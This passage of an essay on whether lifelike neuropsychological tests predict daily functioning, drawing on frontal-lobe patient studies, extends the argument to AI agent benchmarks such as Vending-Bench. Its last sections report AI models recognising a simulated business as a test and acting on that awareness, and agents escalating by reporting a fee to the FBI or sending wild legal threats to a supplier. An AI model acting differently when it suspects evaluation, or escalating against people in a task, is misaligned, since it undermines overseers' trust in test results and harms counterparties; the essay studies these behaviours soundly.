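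Many clinicians explain this more simply. During a test, the examiner provides structure that the patient can no longer produce and doesn't have at home. The examiner gives instructions, says when to start, lays out the materials in order, and keeps the patient on task.

In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000) varied how much of this help people received. They tested 35 patients with frontal damage, 11 with damage elsewhere and 16 people without brain damage. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. Participants sort them one at a time, are told only whether each choice is right, and have to work out which feature counts. After ten correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning.

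All participants first sorted 128 cards in this standard way. The researchers then told them the three possible rules and gave them 64 more cards. Before the patients sorted a final 64 cards, the examiner told them that the first rule was colour, and then announced each change of rule without naming the new rule.

| Help from the examiner | 25 patients with damage to the upper middle or outer side of the frontal lobes | 10 patients with damage confined to the lower middle part |
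|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" only | Clearly impaired | Not impaired |
| The three rules as well | Still impaired | Lost hold of the correct rule more often |
| A warning at each change as well | More than twice as many rules completed, but still fewer than other patients | Near-perfect |

Knowing the rules wasn't enough for the 25 patients in the middle column. Many had already named all three rules unprompted and still sorted by the wrong one. Stuss and colleagues concluded that for most frontal patients, the problem is less a lack of knowledge than a failure to use it. A brief, well-timed warning helped a great deal, as the external-structure account predicts. The delayed-intention account predicts the same result, since a warning is a signal to act on an intention, so the result doesn't favor either account. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because everyone received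 the conditions in the same order.

Announcing the changes made the test less able to detect frontal damage. A considerate examiner or clearer instructions can therefore hide the problem the test is supposed to find.

The ten patients in the last column are more puzzling, because they did well with the least help and got worse when the examiner told them the three rules. Their damage was in roughly the same area as EVR's. After being told the rules, they lost track of a correct rule an average of 2.6 times in 64 cards, compared with 1.7 times in the earlier 128. Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made these patients reflect on something they had been doing automatically. More structure, then, doesn't always improve performance. And if these patients struggle in daily life because it lacks structure, then even the standard card-sorting test must provide enough structure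 for them to do well.

### Fluid intelligence and the many ways to fail

A rival explanation is that frontal patients have lost some fluid intelligence, the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Psychologists measure it with puzzles such as completing a series of shapes. The various tests of executive function may all detect this same loss. Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on intelligence tests, but the Wechsler scales they took draw partly on vocabulary and general knowledge, which can survive a loss of fluid intelligence.

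This account fits the results of many standard tests. Smith and colleagues report that in their earlier studies of several patient groups, adjusting for fluid intelligence removed most of the difference between patients and healthy people on card sorting, verbal fluency and trail making. The same adjustment did not remove most of the difference on lifelike tests.

Their 2022 study compared 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain with 30 healthy people. One test, the Hotel task, resembles the Six Elements Test but is more realistic. People imagine a job interview at a hotel and have nine minutes for three sorting tasks, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order. They can't finish any of the tasks in that time and should spend about three minutes on each. A clock faces away from them, and they can turn it round to check the time whenever they think of it.

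Patients strayed from three minutes per job by a total of 335 seconds on average, compared with 158 for healthy people. The patients also had lower fluid intelligence, with an average IQ of 96 against 107. But the gap on the Hotel task remained after the researchers adjusted for IQ, as did a gap on a test of judgement about short stories from everyday life. Within the groups, IQ accounted for only about 12% of the variation in Hotel scores.

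So a loss of fluid intelligence may explain why patients fail card sorting, but not why they mismanage their time in the Hotel task. Smith and colleagues tested whether the location of the damage could explain this. Damage to a brain network active in many kinds of demanding task was associated with lower IQ (a correlation of −0.53) but didn't predict scores on the lifelike tests. Damage to another network, which they had thought might track the wider situation, didn't predict those scores either. The six patients with the worst results had injuries scattered across the brain. Scores on the lifelike tests were also mostly unrelated to each other, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability underlying them.

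Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks may not require any special control process. Such tasks combine many ordinary processes, and a fault in any of them can spoil the result. Some invented numbers show how this could produce the paradox. Suppose a puzzle takes two mental operations, an errand takes ten, and every operation has to succeed. A healthy person who gets each operation right 95% of the time completes 90% of puzzles and 60% of errands. If an injury lowers the rate to 90%, the patient still completes 81% of puzzles but only 35% of errands. The same damage causes both declines, but an examiner could easily miss the smaller one on puzzles.

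Other researchers do link failure at errands to damage in particular regions. Tranel's results point to the ventromedial cortex, Goel and colleagues' to the right side of area 10, and Burgess's to several areas, including area 10 and the outer side of the right frontal lobe. Smith and colleagues had few patients and could easily have missed a moderate effect of location. But the others also disagree about which regions matter, roughly as one would expect if many different injuries can make patients fail at errands.

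The accounts may be compatible, since forgetting to switch tasks could be one of many ways to fail, and a common one after frontal damage. But they suggest different ways to improve the tests. If most patients lack the same ability, a short test that isolates it should be enough, but if each patient fails for a different reason, the only adequate test may be to watch people do a variety of errands.

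### How the cases came to light

Researchers wrote about EVR and the three head-injury patients because these patients' daily lives had gone wrong in ways their test results didn't explain, so they aren't a random sample. Poor performance on both tests and errands would have surprised nobody, and a patient who did well on both might never have seen a specialist.

*E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury to the right frontal lobe who performed as well as comparison subjects on the Tower of London and most other standard tests. He also reported no neuropsychological problems in his family, social or professional life over nine years, so his normal scores appear to have reflected how well he functioned in daily life.

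Standard planning tests also detect frontal damage fairly often. In 1982, Shallice found that patients with damage towards the front left of the brain did worse on the Tower of London than patients with damage elsewhere. Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in 1990 that patients who had frontal tissue removed needed more moves than healthy people on a computerised version. In the Brazilian study, verbal fluency and trail making tests identified the same left frontal patients as the Six Elements Test, and the ten patients who had trouble preparing a meal also had many problems on paper tests.

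Tranel's study shows the paradox in patients chosen for the location of their brain damage, not for passing tests and failing at errands. It compared nine patients with ventromedial damage on both sides with eight who had other prefrontal damage, 17 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and the 20 healthy people. On card sorting and trail making, the ventromedial patients did about as well as the other patients, and their average scores were not in the impaired range. In the mall they made 7.6 errors on average, against 5.9 for the other prefrontal patients, 4.5 for those with damage elsewhere and 3.4 for healthy people. The ventromedial patients' differences from the healthy people and from those with damage outside the prefrontal cortex were statistically significant.

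This is good evidence that the pattern isn't confined to a few remarkable individuals. But the Six Elements Test did not separate the groups: the ventromedial patients attempted an average of 3.7 of its six tasks and healthy people 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Across all the patients, some of the standard scores also correlated with performance on the newer tests. Where Tranel found a reliable correlation, card sorting or trail making accounted for roughly 20 to 35% of the variation, leaving most of it unexplained.

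### One case is enough to prove one thing

A single well-documented patient can refute a universal claim. Shallice and Burgess's two high-scoring patients refute the claim that anyone who passes the standard tests can also manage a morning's errands. Goel and colleagues' results refute the claim that anyone who can plan a solution to a tower problem can plan in the real world. So the abilities these tests measure are not sufficient for running errands or planning in the real world.

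The cases don't prove that tower problems and errands require entirely different abilities. A mild general weakness could have little effect on a short puzzle but cause failure on a long errand, as in the example with invented success rates. Patients who fail the puzzle but manage errands as well as ever would be stronger evidence for separate abilities, because a difference in difficulty couldn't easily explain both patterns.

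The cases also can't show how common the gap is. A neuropsychologist who looks for puzzling patients could publish the same three case reports whether 10 or 300 in every thousand frontal patients pass the tests and fail in daily life. A good test score would be very reassuring if the number were 10, but much less so if it were 300. To find the actual rate, researchers have to test people without regard to how their lives are going and then see how they get on.

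## Whether tests that resemble daily life predict it better

The evidence that tests resembling daily life predict it better is weak, and in one direct comparison abstract tests were the better predictors. Because patients can pass puzzles and still fail at errands, neuropsychologists have designed more than 50 tests of executive function since the 1990s that imitate everyday activities. Many of these researchers expected verisimilitude (a test's resemblance to daily life) to bring veridicality (its power to predict daily life).

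### The case for starting from daily life

Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, argue that the standard tests of executive function were never designed for the questions clinicians now ask. Two examples are card sorting and the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. Both grew out of experiments based on theories that have since gone out of favour. Researchers kept using such tests partly because they were studying constructs, meaning hypothetical mental abilities such as inhibition, and an artificial task seemed a good way to isolate one.

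Burgess and colleagues propose that test designers start with something people have to do, such as a morning's shopping, and build a task that makes the same demands in a form an examiner can score. Their examples are the Multiple Errands and Six Elements tests. A clinician can explain to a patient's family without any theory why forgetting half a shopping list matters, but explaining why a low card-sorting score matters takes a much longer chain of inference.

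Burgess and colleagues make a sensible argument about how to design tests, but it isn't evidence of how well those tests predict daily life. They say only that their approach could "in principle" produce tests better suited to clinicians, and they accept that the older tests are useful.

Alderman and colleagues (2003) had already provided some evidence in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*. They wanted an errands test that would suit the patients a clinic usually sees, not just highly intelligent people like the three in the 1991 report. Neurological patients did worse on it than 46 healthy people, even after an adjustment for general intelligence. The patients also made different kinds of errors, and a scoring method that took account of this identified the patients much better.

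Some patients mainly broke the rules and others mainly left tasks undone, and each pattern was associated with different symptoms in everyday life. Alderman and colleagues traced the failures to two independent causes, memory problems and difficulty getting started. This fits with what Smith and colleagues suggested, that people can fail at an errand in many ways.

Many of the patients studied by Alderman and colleagues passed traditional tests of frontal lobe function but failed the errands, and this pattern was strongly associated with problems in their daily lives. This is better evidence than the famous case reports, which described a few people whose lives had gone puzzlingly wrong. It suggests that an errands test can detect something the traditional tests miss. However, the result relies only on whether patients passed or failed, so it doesn't show which test would predict better if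 clinicians used the full range of scores.

A summary of evidence by Monash Health (2024), an Australian health service, describes an earlier study of an errands test for hospitals. One category of error on the test strongly predicted patients' everyday difficulties, but one other test correlated with them almost as well. The researchers still preferred the errands test because they thought it more helpful for assessment and rehabilitation. That is a good reason to use it, since a therapist can see what went wrong and work on it, but it isn't evidence that the test predicts everyday difficulties better.

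### Abstract tests predict too

Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (1998), in *The ecological validity of tests of executive function*, found that all six tests they studied predicted at least some of patients' problems in daily life. They tested 92 patients with various neurological conditions and 216 other people, took ten measures of executive function from the tests, and asked relatives or carers about the patients' everyday problems. Different tests were related to different groups of symptoms, so a single test probably covers only part of daily life, however realistic it is.

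Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe reviewed the wider literature in *The ecological validity of neuropsychological tests* (2003) and found that many neuropsychological tests predict everyday cognitive functioning moderately well. The tests predicted best when the outcome matched the ability tested, as when a memory test predicts everyday forgetting. They listed several questions that needed more research, including whether it matters if a test is designed to resemble daily life or to predict it.

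In a later review, Marcotte and colleagues report that meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) consistently find that cognition accounts for an average of 21–27% of the variation in everyday functioning, a moderate correlation of about 0.5. Individual studies range from 0 to 80%. For job performance, the range is 4–30%.

Tests of executive function may be the most consistent predictors of daily functioning. The harder part of the Trail Making Test was the best single predictor in people with mild cognitive impairment. It doesn't resemble daily life, and some patients with frontal lobe damage pass it despite having trouble with errands.

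Marcotte and colleagues also describe a study by Ziemnik and Suchy, who counted people's pills each week to measure how accurately they took their medicines. An abstract test, in which people performed a sequence of movements, predicted this accuracy better than a lifelike test, in which they filled a pillbox in the laboratory.

One possible reason is that the pillbox test copied the objects used in taking medicine but left out the hardest part, which is remembering to take it. Someone in the laboratory hands you the box and tells you to begin, while at home you have to remember the pills yourself, perhaps while getting ready for work. But people at home can also set alarms or leave the box beside the kettle, and a laboratory test usually gives them no chance to use such reminders. A lifelike test can therefore be easier than the real task for some people and harder for others.

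A test that resembles daily life may also imitate the wrong version of a task. A test that asks people to write a cheque is realistic only for those who still pay by cheque. Marcotte and colleagues warn that a test that closely matches one activity in one setting may be less informative about other activities than a test covering a wider range.

### One label for two properties

These findings might have settled the matter sooner if researchers had agreed on what they meant by "ecological validity". The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the 1940s for how well a perception indicates the actual properties of the thing perceived. Neuropsychologists later used it differently, to mean that a test resembles daily life, that it predicts how people function there, or both.

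Of 90 articles from 1998 to 2022 that used the term "ecological validity" for lifelike tests of executive function, only 28 defined it. Fourteen of these definitions required a test both to resemble daily activities and to predict daily functioning, ten required only prediction, and four required only resemblance. Three of the 90 articles claimed ecological validity for a test even though their own results showed no relation between its scores and daily functioning. Some researchers have called tests that imitate real activities "inherently ecologically valid", which implies that their validity doesn't need to be checked.

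The double meaning makes a bad argument look good:

1. Lifelike tests are ecologically valid.
2. Ecologically valid tests predict daily life.
3. So lifelike tests predict daily life.

"Ecological validity" can mean that a test resembles daily life or that it predicts how people do in daily life. Some arguments confuse the two, reasoning that a test has ecological validity because it resembles daily life, and therefore predicts it. This conclusion follows only if the term means the same thing in both steps, but the first step relies on resemblance and the second on prediction. A similar mistake makes abstract tests look useless, because it treats their lack of resemblance to daily life as proof that they can't predict it.

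*Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) examines the evidence in 32 articles that reported that a lifelike test was ecologically valid. Only 19 based the claim on how well scores predicted everyday outcomes. The others relied on evidence such as correlations with other tests, participants' comments, or differences between groups. Group differences can mislead because a test can separate patients from healthy people very well without showing which patients will manage at home.

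The great majority of the 19 articles that did look at prediction used small samples, measured the outcome with rating scales, and didn't adjust for other variables or for the number of comparisons. If a researcher compares a useless test with 20 outcomes, about one of the comparisons will look statistically significant by chance. So most of the evidence for these tests is weak, but that doesn't show that the tests fail to predict. To find that out, researchers had to give both kinds of test to the same people and compare how well each predicted daily life.

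### Ninety-three people and three kinds of daily functioning

Suchy, Mora and colleagues (2024) did this in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS* with 93 adults aged 60 to 85. All lived independently, and none reported a diagnosis of dementia or another significant neurological disorder.

The lifelike test was the Modified Six Elements Test, a ten-minute version of Shallice and Burgess's task-switching test. It is part of the only lifelike set of executive tests that clinicians regularly use. The score is the number of tasks attempted, minus one point for each broken rule and one point for spending more than 271 seconds on any one task.

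The abstract tests were four timed tests from the Delis-Kaplan Executive Function System (D-KEFS). Three were versions of trail making, verbal fluency and the Stroop test. In the other, people joined dots to draw as many different designs as they could. Suchy and colleagues averaged the four results into one score.

They then measured daily functioning in three ways. People filled in a questionnaire about how independently they managed in seven areas of life. In the laboratory, people did five timed tasks, such as finding a number in a phone book, making change and reading the instructions on a medicine bottle.

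For the third measure, people did brief tasks at home six days a week for three weeks, such as paying a utility bill or cancelling a doctor's appointment. Each task had to be done within a set period, such as nine to eleven in the morning, which changed from day to day. People earned points for being on time and accurate. Of the 81 people who filled in a form afterwards, 91% agreed that the tasks were like the ones they usually did.

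The home tasks came after the tests, so the study could check whether the scores predicted later behaviour. Most earlier studies had measured test performance and everyday tasks at about the same time. When both are measured together, a bad night's sleep could lower both scores and make them look more closely related than they usually are.

The table shows the size of each correlation, ignoring its sign because some of the scales run in opposite directions.

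| Measure of daily functioning | Correlation with Six Elements | Correlation with D-KEFS | Further variation explained by D-KEFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at home over three weeks | 0.22 | 0.38 | 12% |
| Timed tasks in the laboratory | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.51 | 25% |
| Questionnaire | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.27 | 9% |

The last column shows how much the D-KEFS score improves prediction over the Six Elements score alone. For the home tasks, the Six Elements score alone explains about 5% of the variation. Adding the D-KEFS score raises this to about 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The D-KEFS score alone explains about 14%, and adding the Six Elements score raises this by only two or three points, which could easily be chance. Once the D-KEFS score was known, the Six Elements score didn't make a statistically reliable contribution to predicting any of the three outcomes.

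The D-KEFS score still predicted all three outcomes after Suchy and colleagues adjusted for age, education, depression, general cognitive status and processing speed. For the home tasks, though, the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

People's performance at home was unrelated to their performance in the laboratory or to their answers on the questionnaire, so the three outcomes didn't all measure the same thing. For example, someone might read a medicine label quickly when an examiner hands them the bottle, but forget to ring the doctor before eleven.

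The home tasks were the only outcome that correlated significantly with the Six Elements Test. Suchy and colleagues suggest this is because both are loosely structured and require people to remember to do things without being prompted. This agrees with Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe's finding that tests predict best when the outcome matches the ability tested. The Six Elements Test may therefore capture a real but small part of daily life.

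### Objections to the comparison

The clearest limitation is that these people were healthy. Many of them scored near the top of the Six Elements Test, so it could do little to distinguish between them. A test designed to detect serious impairment might do that very well and still be useless for predicting which of two healthy pensioners will forget a bill. Suchy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which test would predict better in a more impaired group. Alderman and colleagues studied more impaired patients, so both findings could be correct for the people tested.

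When Suchy and colleagues removed the two of the 93 people who had mildly impaired cognition, the rank correlation between the Six Elements Test and the home tasks fell from 0.23, which was barely significant, to 0.20, which narrowly missed significance. They concluded that these two people had driven the result, but I would not read much into such a small change.

Another objection is that the study compared one lifelike test with an average of four abstract ones, and averaging covers more abilities and cancels out some of the random error. Suchy and colleagues therefore also tried each D-KEFS test alone. In nine of the twelve combinations of test and outcome, the abstract test still predicted the outcome after adjusting for the Six Elements score, and trail making did so for all three outcomes. This answers much of the objection, though an average of all six tests in the lifelike set might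 have predicted better than the Six Elements Test alone.

With 93 people, the gap between correlations of 0.38 and 0.22 for the home tasks could easily have arisen by chance, but the gap between 0.51 and 0.12 for the laboratory tasks probably didn't. The evidence that the abstract tests predict better is therefore much stronger for the laboratory tasks than for the home tasks, which were closer to daily life. The laboratory tasks were also timed, as the D-KEFS tests were, which may have raised the correlations between them. Even so, the lifelike test didn't predict any outcome better than the abstract tests did.

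Small samples may also explain why earlier studies of the Six Elements Test disagreed. Half of them had fewer than about 48 participants. If the true correlation is 0.22, a study with 48 participants would find a statistically significant correlation only about one time in three.

Finally, Suchy worked on the pillbox study as well as this one. Researchers elsewhere should repeat the comparison, preferably with patients.

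### What an unreliable test hides

A test can measure the right ability and still predict badly because its scores are noisy. Psychologists often measure this noise by giving people the same test twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the test's retest reliability, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others. In earlier studies, retest reliability was 0.43 to 0.48 for the Modified Six Elements Test and 0.90 for the D-KEFS average.

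Noise weakens a test's correlation with anything else, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose two tests measure abilities that each have a true correlation of 0.5 with daily functioning, and that we can measure daily functioning without error. If the first test has a reliability of 0.45, its observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.45, or about 0.34. If the second has a reliability of 0.90, its observed correlation will be about 0.47. The second test will seem to explain twice as much of the variation in daily functioning (22% against 11%), even though the two abilities are equally correlated with it.

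The same formula gives a rough idea of how much noise contributed to Suchy and colleagues' results. Correcting for the reliability of the tests raises the correlations with the home tasks from 0.22 to 0.33 for the Six Elements Test and from 0.38 to 0.40 for the D-KEFS, which narrows the gap between them from 0.16 to 0.07. For the laboratory tasks, the corrected correlations are still below 0.2 for the Six Elements Test and above 0.5 for the D-KEFS, so noise can't explain that gap. These corrections use reliabilities from other groups of people, and the Six Elements Test may be even less reliable among healthy people whose scores barely differ.

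The corrected figures can't improve a clinician's prediction about a patient, because the patient's score still contains the noise, but they can help a test's designers decide what to fix. If the test measures the right ability unreliably, they can make it longer or average several versions. By a standard formula, averaging two equivalent versions of a test with a reliability of 0.45 raises the reliability to 0.62. Reaching 0.90 would take eleven versions. That would be hard with the Six Elements Test, since people might well work out a good strategy after the first few.

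### Useful predictions with many exceptions

A correlation of about 0.5 between tests and daily life guarantees many exceptions, so it is consistent with patients like EVR, who had superior intelligence but couldn't choose a restaurant.

Suppose that test scores and daily functioning are jointly normal with correlation r, which is the usual simple model of two correlated measures. The probability that someone above the median on the test is below the median in daily functioning is then arccos(r)/π. When r is 0.5, this probability is one in three.

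| Correlation | People above the median on the test who are below it in daily life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.22 | 43% |
| 0.38 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 14% |

When the correlation is 0.5, two thirds of the people with above-average scores do better than average in daily life, compared with one third of the people with below-average scores. That difference is still useful to a hospital deciding which patients to visit first, but an error rate of one in three is alarming when a court is deciding whether one particular person can live alone.

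In the same model, about seven in every thousand people who score in the top tenth on the test are in the bottom tenth in daily life. A specialist who sees enough patients will eventually meet some of them, and they are the most likely to appear in case reports. So there can be a collection of striking cases even if the test predicts moderately well for most people.

The model doesn't explain why any particular person is an exception. For example, EVR's life changed after surgery damaged his brain, and noise in a test score doesn't account for that change.

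### What this means for other benchmarks

Anyone can judge whether a test resembles daily life by looking at its tasks, but researchers have to measure whether its scores predict a particular outcome in a particular population. They need to choose the outcome in advance, test a sample of the people or systems they care about, and see whether the scores predict the outcome better than existing measures do.

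Suchy and colleagues want neuropsychologists to stop using the term "ecological validity" and instead say what a test can do for a given population. Their own results show that the D-KEFS predicts how well healthy older adults do timed tasks in a laboratory. A clinician can tell when that claim applies more easily than with the broader claim that the D-KEFS is "ecologically valid".

The same standard applies to AI benchmarks. Terminal-Bench looks much more like a programmer's work than ARC-AGI-3 does, but this doesn't establish which of them better predicts how agents will do on paid projects. A correlation measured on last year's agents also may not hold for this year's, because the benchmark may be as easy for them as the Six Elements Test was for many healthy pensioners.

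## Whether the argument from patients applies to AI agents

GPT-6 Astra wins nearly all its ARC-AGI-3 games but fails most freelance projects, much as some patients with brain injuries solve tower puzzles but can't shop from a list. A brain injury and a training run have little in common, so it matters how much of the case against trusting game scores depends on evidence from patients.

### The argument in four steps

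1. A structured test does part of the planning for the test-taker, for example by stating the goal and presenting one problem at a time.
2. Daily life and open-ended work leave that part to whoever is doing them.
3. In people, brain damage can take away the ability to plan without this help and spare the ability to plan with it.
4. So a high score on a structured test doesn't establish that an AI agent can plan without the help.

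The first two steps of the argument are about tasks, so they apply to any test-taker, whether a person or a program, and they support most of the conclusion without the evidence from patients. If an examiner always announces when to switch tasks, the score doesn't measure whether the test-taker would have switched unprompted.

The patients show that people can have the abilities a test measures and still lack one it doesn't. This answers the objection that the test could still predict the missing ability because anyone who has the others will have it too. By analogy, the patients make a similar gap in AI agents more plausible, but only tests of agents can show that there is one.

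*The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* describes how patients with damage at the very front of the brain struggle when several courses of action are open, when they have to decide for themselves what to do and when, and when they must alternate between tasks. An AI agent doing office work would often face the same situations.

The conclusion is modest. A stronger claim, such as that high game scores usually hide poor real-world planning, would require knowing how often the gap occurs, and the case reports don't establish that even for people.

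### How a model differs from a patient

Patients had ordinary abilities before their injuries. EVR managed his work and family life until his surgery, so the later gap between his test scores and his daily life was a change with a known cause. A model never had the usual human set of abilities, so it may just be better at games than at jobs, with no particular faculty missing. *Commentary on Thomas* warns against uncritically applying the usual inferences from patients to any disorder, including those people are born with, and models are much further from the original cases.

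This difference weakens the analogy but strengthens the conclusion. A healthy person's high planning score is some evidence of everyday competence because the two tend to go together in people, but we can't assume that they go together in a model.

Language researchers have made this comparison more carefully. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) points to people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, who can still play chess and do arithmetic. It recommends testing a language model's reasoning separately from its command of language. The evidence from patients suggests what to test, but conclusions about models have to come from the models' own results. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) reasons from what a model's design lacks rather than from what the model has lost. *Language Impairment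 as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging trained models produced specific language problems, although the circuits involved overlapped a good deal. Researchers could similarly damage an agent that handles long jobs well and check whether it still solves puzzles.

Test norms are another difference. A neuropsychologist interprets a score by comparing it with the scores of many other people, some of whose daily lives researchers have studied. A model with the same score doesn't belong to that population. The correlation of about 0.5 between cognitive tests and everyday functioning was measured in people and could be higher or lower for models.

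Models may also have trained on material like the test. This would normally raise their scores more than it improves the underlying ability, but recognising a test can also lower a score. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised a simulated vending business as a benchmark and recalled how the benchmark's paper had modelled customer demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as a test question, and it came twelfth. The benchmark's developer thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result.

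This may be a common problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is hard to know whether to correct a score up or down.

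Finally, a harness can give a model notes and stored context, much as a therapist gives a patient a diary. A clinician may want to know how the patient manages without the diary, but an agent normally uses its harness on the job too, so testing the two together is reasonable. This becomes a problem when the game and the job use different harnesses, since memory settings alone can change a game score a great deal.

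### Double dissociations

A patient who solves puzzles but fails at errands shows a single dissociation. A double dissociation also requires a second patient with the reverse pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech but not understanding it, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding but not production.

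A single case could just mean that errands are harder. But suppose a second patient does better than the first at errands and worse at puzzles. If one general ability, p, determined both scores, and having more of it never lowered either, the second patient would need both more p and less p than the first. This is impossible, so no single ability of this kind explains the scores. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of this.

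The proof relies on the assumption that more of the ability never hurts performance. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) object that, without that assumption, a single process can produce even a double dissociation. For example, a willingness to take risks might help an agent in a game with free retries but bankrupt it when it runs a business.

A double dissociation also doesn't show that two tasks use separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, points out that two tasks can share almost all their mechanisms and still dissociate if each needs one small part that the other doesn't, and those parts are damaged. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can arise in neural networks that have no clearly separable parts. A forecaster can mostly ignore this dispute, because if two agents reliably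 swap places between two tests, the forecaster can't tell from one test which agent is better at the other, whatever the mechanism.

AI agents do swap places. In *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through 138 tasks, including building the visible parts of websites and doing research. These are percentage scores for three models from late 2025:

| Model | Website front ends | Research |
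|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 64.4 |

The first two rows form a double dissociation. Favouritism by the AI judges probably doesn't explain the gaps. A Gemini model helped to mark the websites and a Claude model marked written work, so each might have favoured its own family, but the judges agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 50 tasks, and the gaps are around 30 points.

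The bigger limitation is that both kinds of task came with detailed marking criteria, and Li and colleagues used a simulated user to tell agents which criteria they had failed. The result therefore shows that agents' skills can separate by subject, but not that planning with help separates from planning without it. A double dissociation would show this second separation. Astra's results on games and freelance projects are one half of it, and the other half would be an agent that does worse than Astra on the games and better on the projects.

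### Running a vending machine in 2025

The closest AI equivalent of the Six Elements Test is a simulated business, in which an agent has several ongoing duties and must decide when to work on each. The goal is usually to finish with as much money as possible, which a program can measure. So, as with the Six Elements Test, a vague goal can't explain an agent's failure.

An early example is *Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025). The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order by email, set prices, collect the cash and tell a second program, which stands in for a human worker, when to restock the vending machine. Each duty is simple. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the agent can see only the latest 30,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of its history, though it can save notes and look them up later.

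Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, well ahead of the $844 made by the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs in which its behavior broke down.

The trouble usually began when an agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email, that the goods were already in storage. They might arrive later in the day, so its attempt to restock failed. Waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem, but the agents often made it worse. In one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly wild legal threats over goods that had arrived. Some agents forgot orders, and even in its most profitable run Sonnet bought new stock when it should have used what it had in storage.

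Backlund and Petersson checked whether these failures happened because the context window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Sonnet's window filled on day 51 on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its window would have filled. They concluded that the decline couldn't be explained by growing input alone.

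That seems right, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. Once the window was full, the agent began losing its oldest messages, so a failure 50 days later could have come from lost information. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one, which is evidence against forgetting as the cause. With only five runs per model, neither result is very strong evidence.

### The same business in 2026

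Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has since made the job harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. The business runs for a simulated year, suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. The table gives average final balances for some of the 2026 models, to the nearest $100, from the outlet's November report and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

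| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The failure that has declined most is stopping work partway through a run. In 2025, every model did much less after about 120 simulated days, and each model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended. Andon Labs reports that the best models now work at a steady rate all year. The new reminder tools may explain some of the change since 2025. They can't explain the improvement within Vending-Bench 2, where all the models have them and the record has risen by about $822 a month.

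Models still make smaller memory errors, and Andon Labs finds that they misremember prices all the time. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. Mistakes like these reduce an agent's profit without ending its business.

Other developers have built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of a supermarket, single online shops, and groups of up to four online shops that share a warehouse. It also notes that a final balance gives little information about why an agent did well or badly, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions.

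All these simulations specify which business the agent runs. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets the agent choose and uses real money. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little.

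I wouldn't conclude much from this about agents' ability to plan without help, because most businesses started by people would probably also lose money in their first 77 hours. But it does show how a crisp measure can mislead in an open-ended task, since ranking by profit over so short a period rewarded the model that did the least business.

A job also requires more than staying organised for a year. None of the six models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

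### Do agents make the same mistakes as patients?

Some of the 2025 errors closely resemble the patients'. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day and never retrieved one, much like the patients who could repeat their instructions but didn't act on them. Haiku pursued one supplier for weeks while its business collapsed, as patients spend most of the Six Elements Test on one task.

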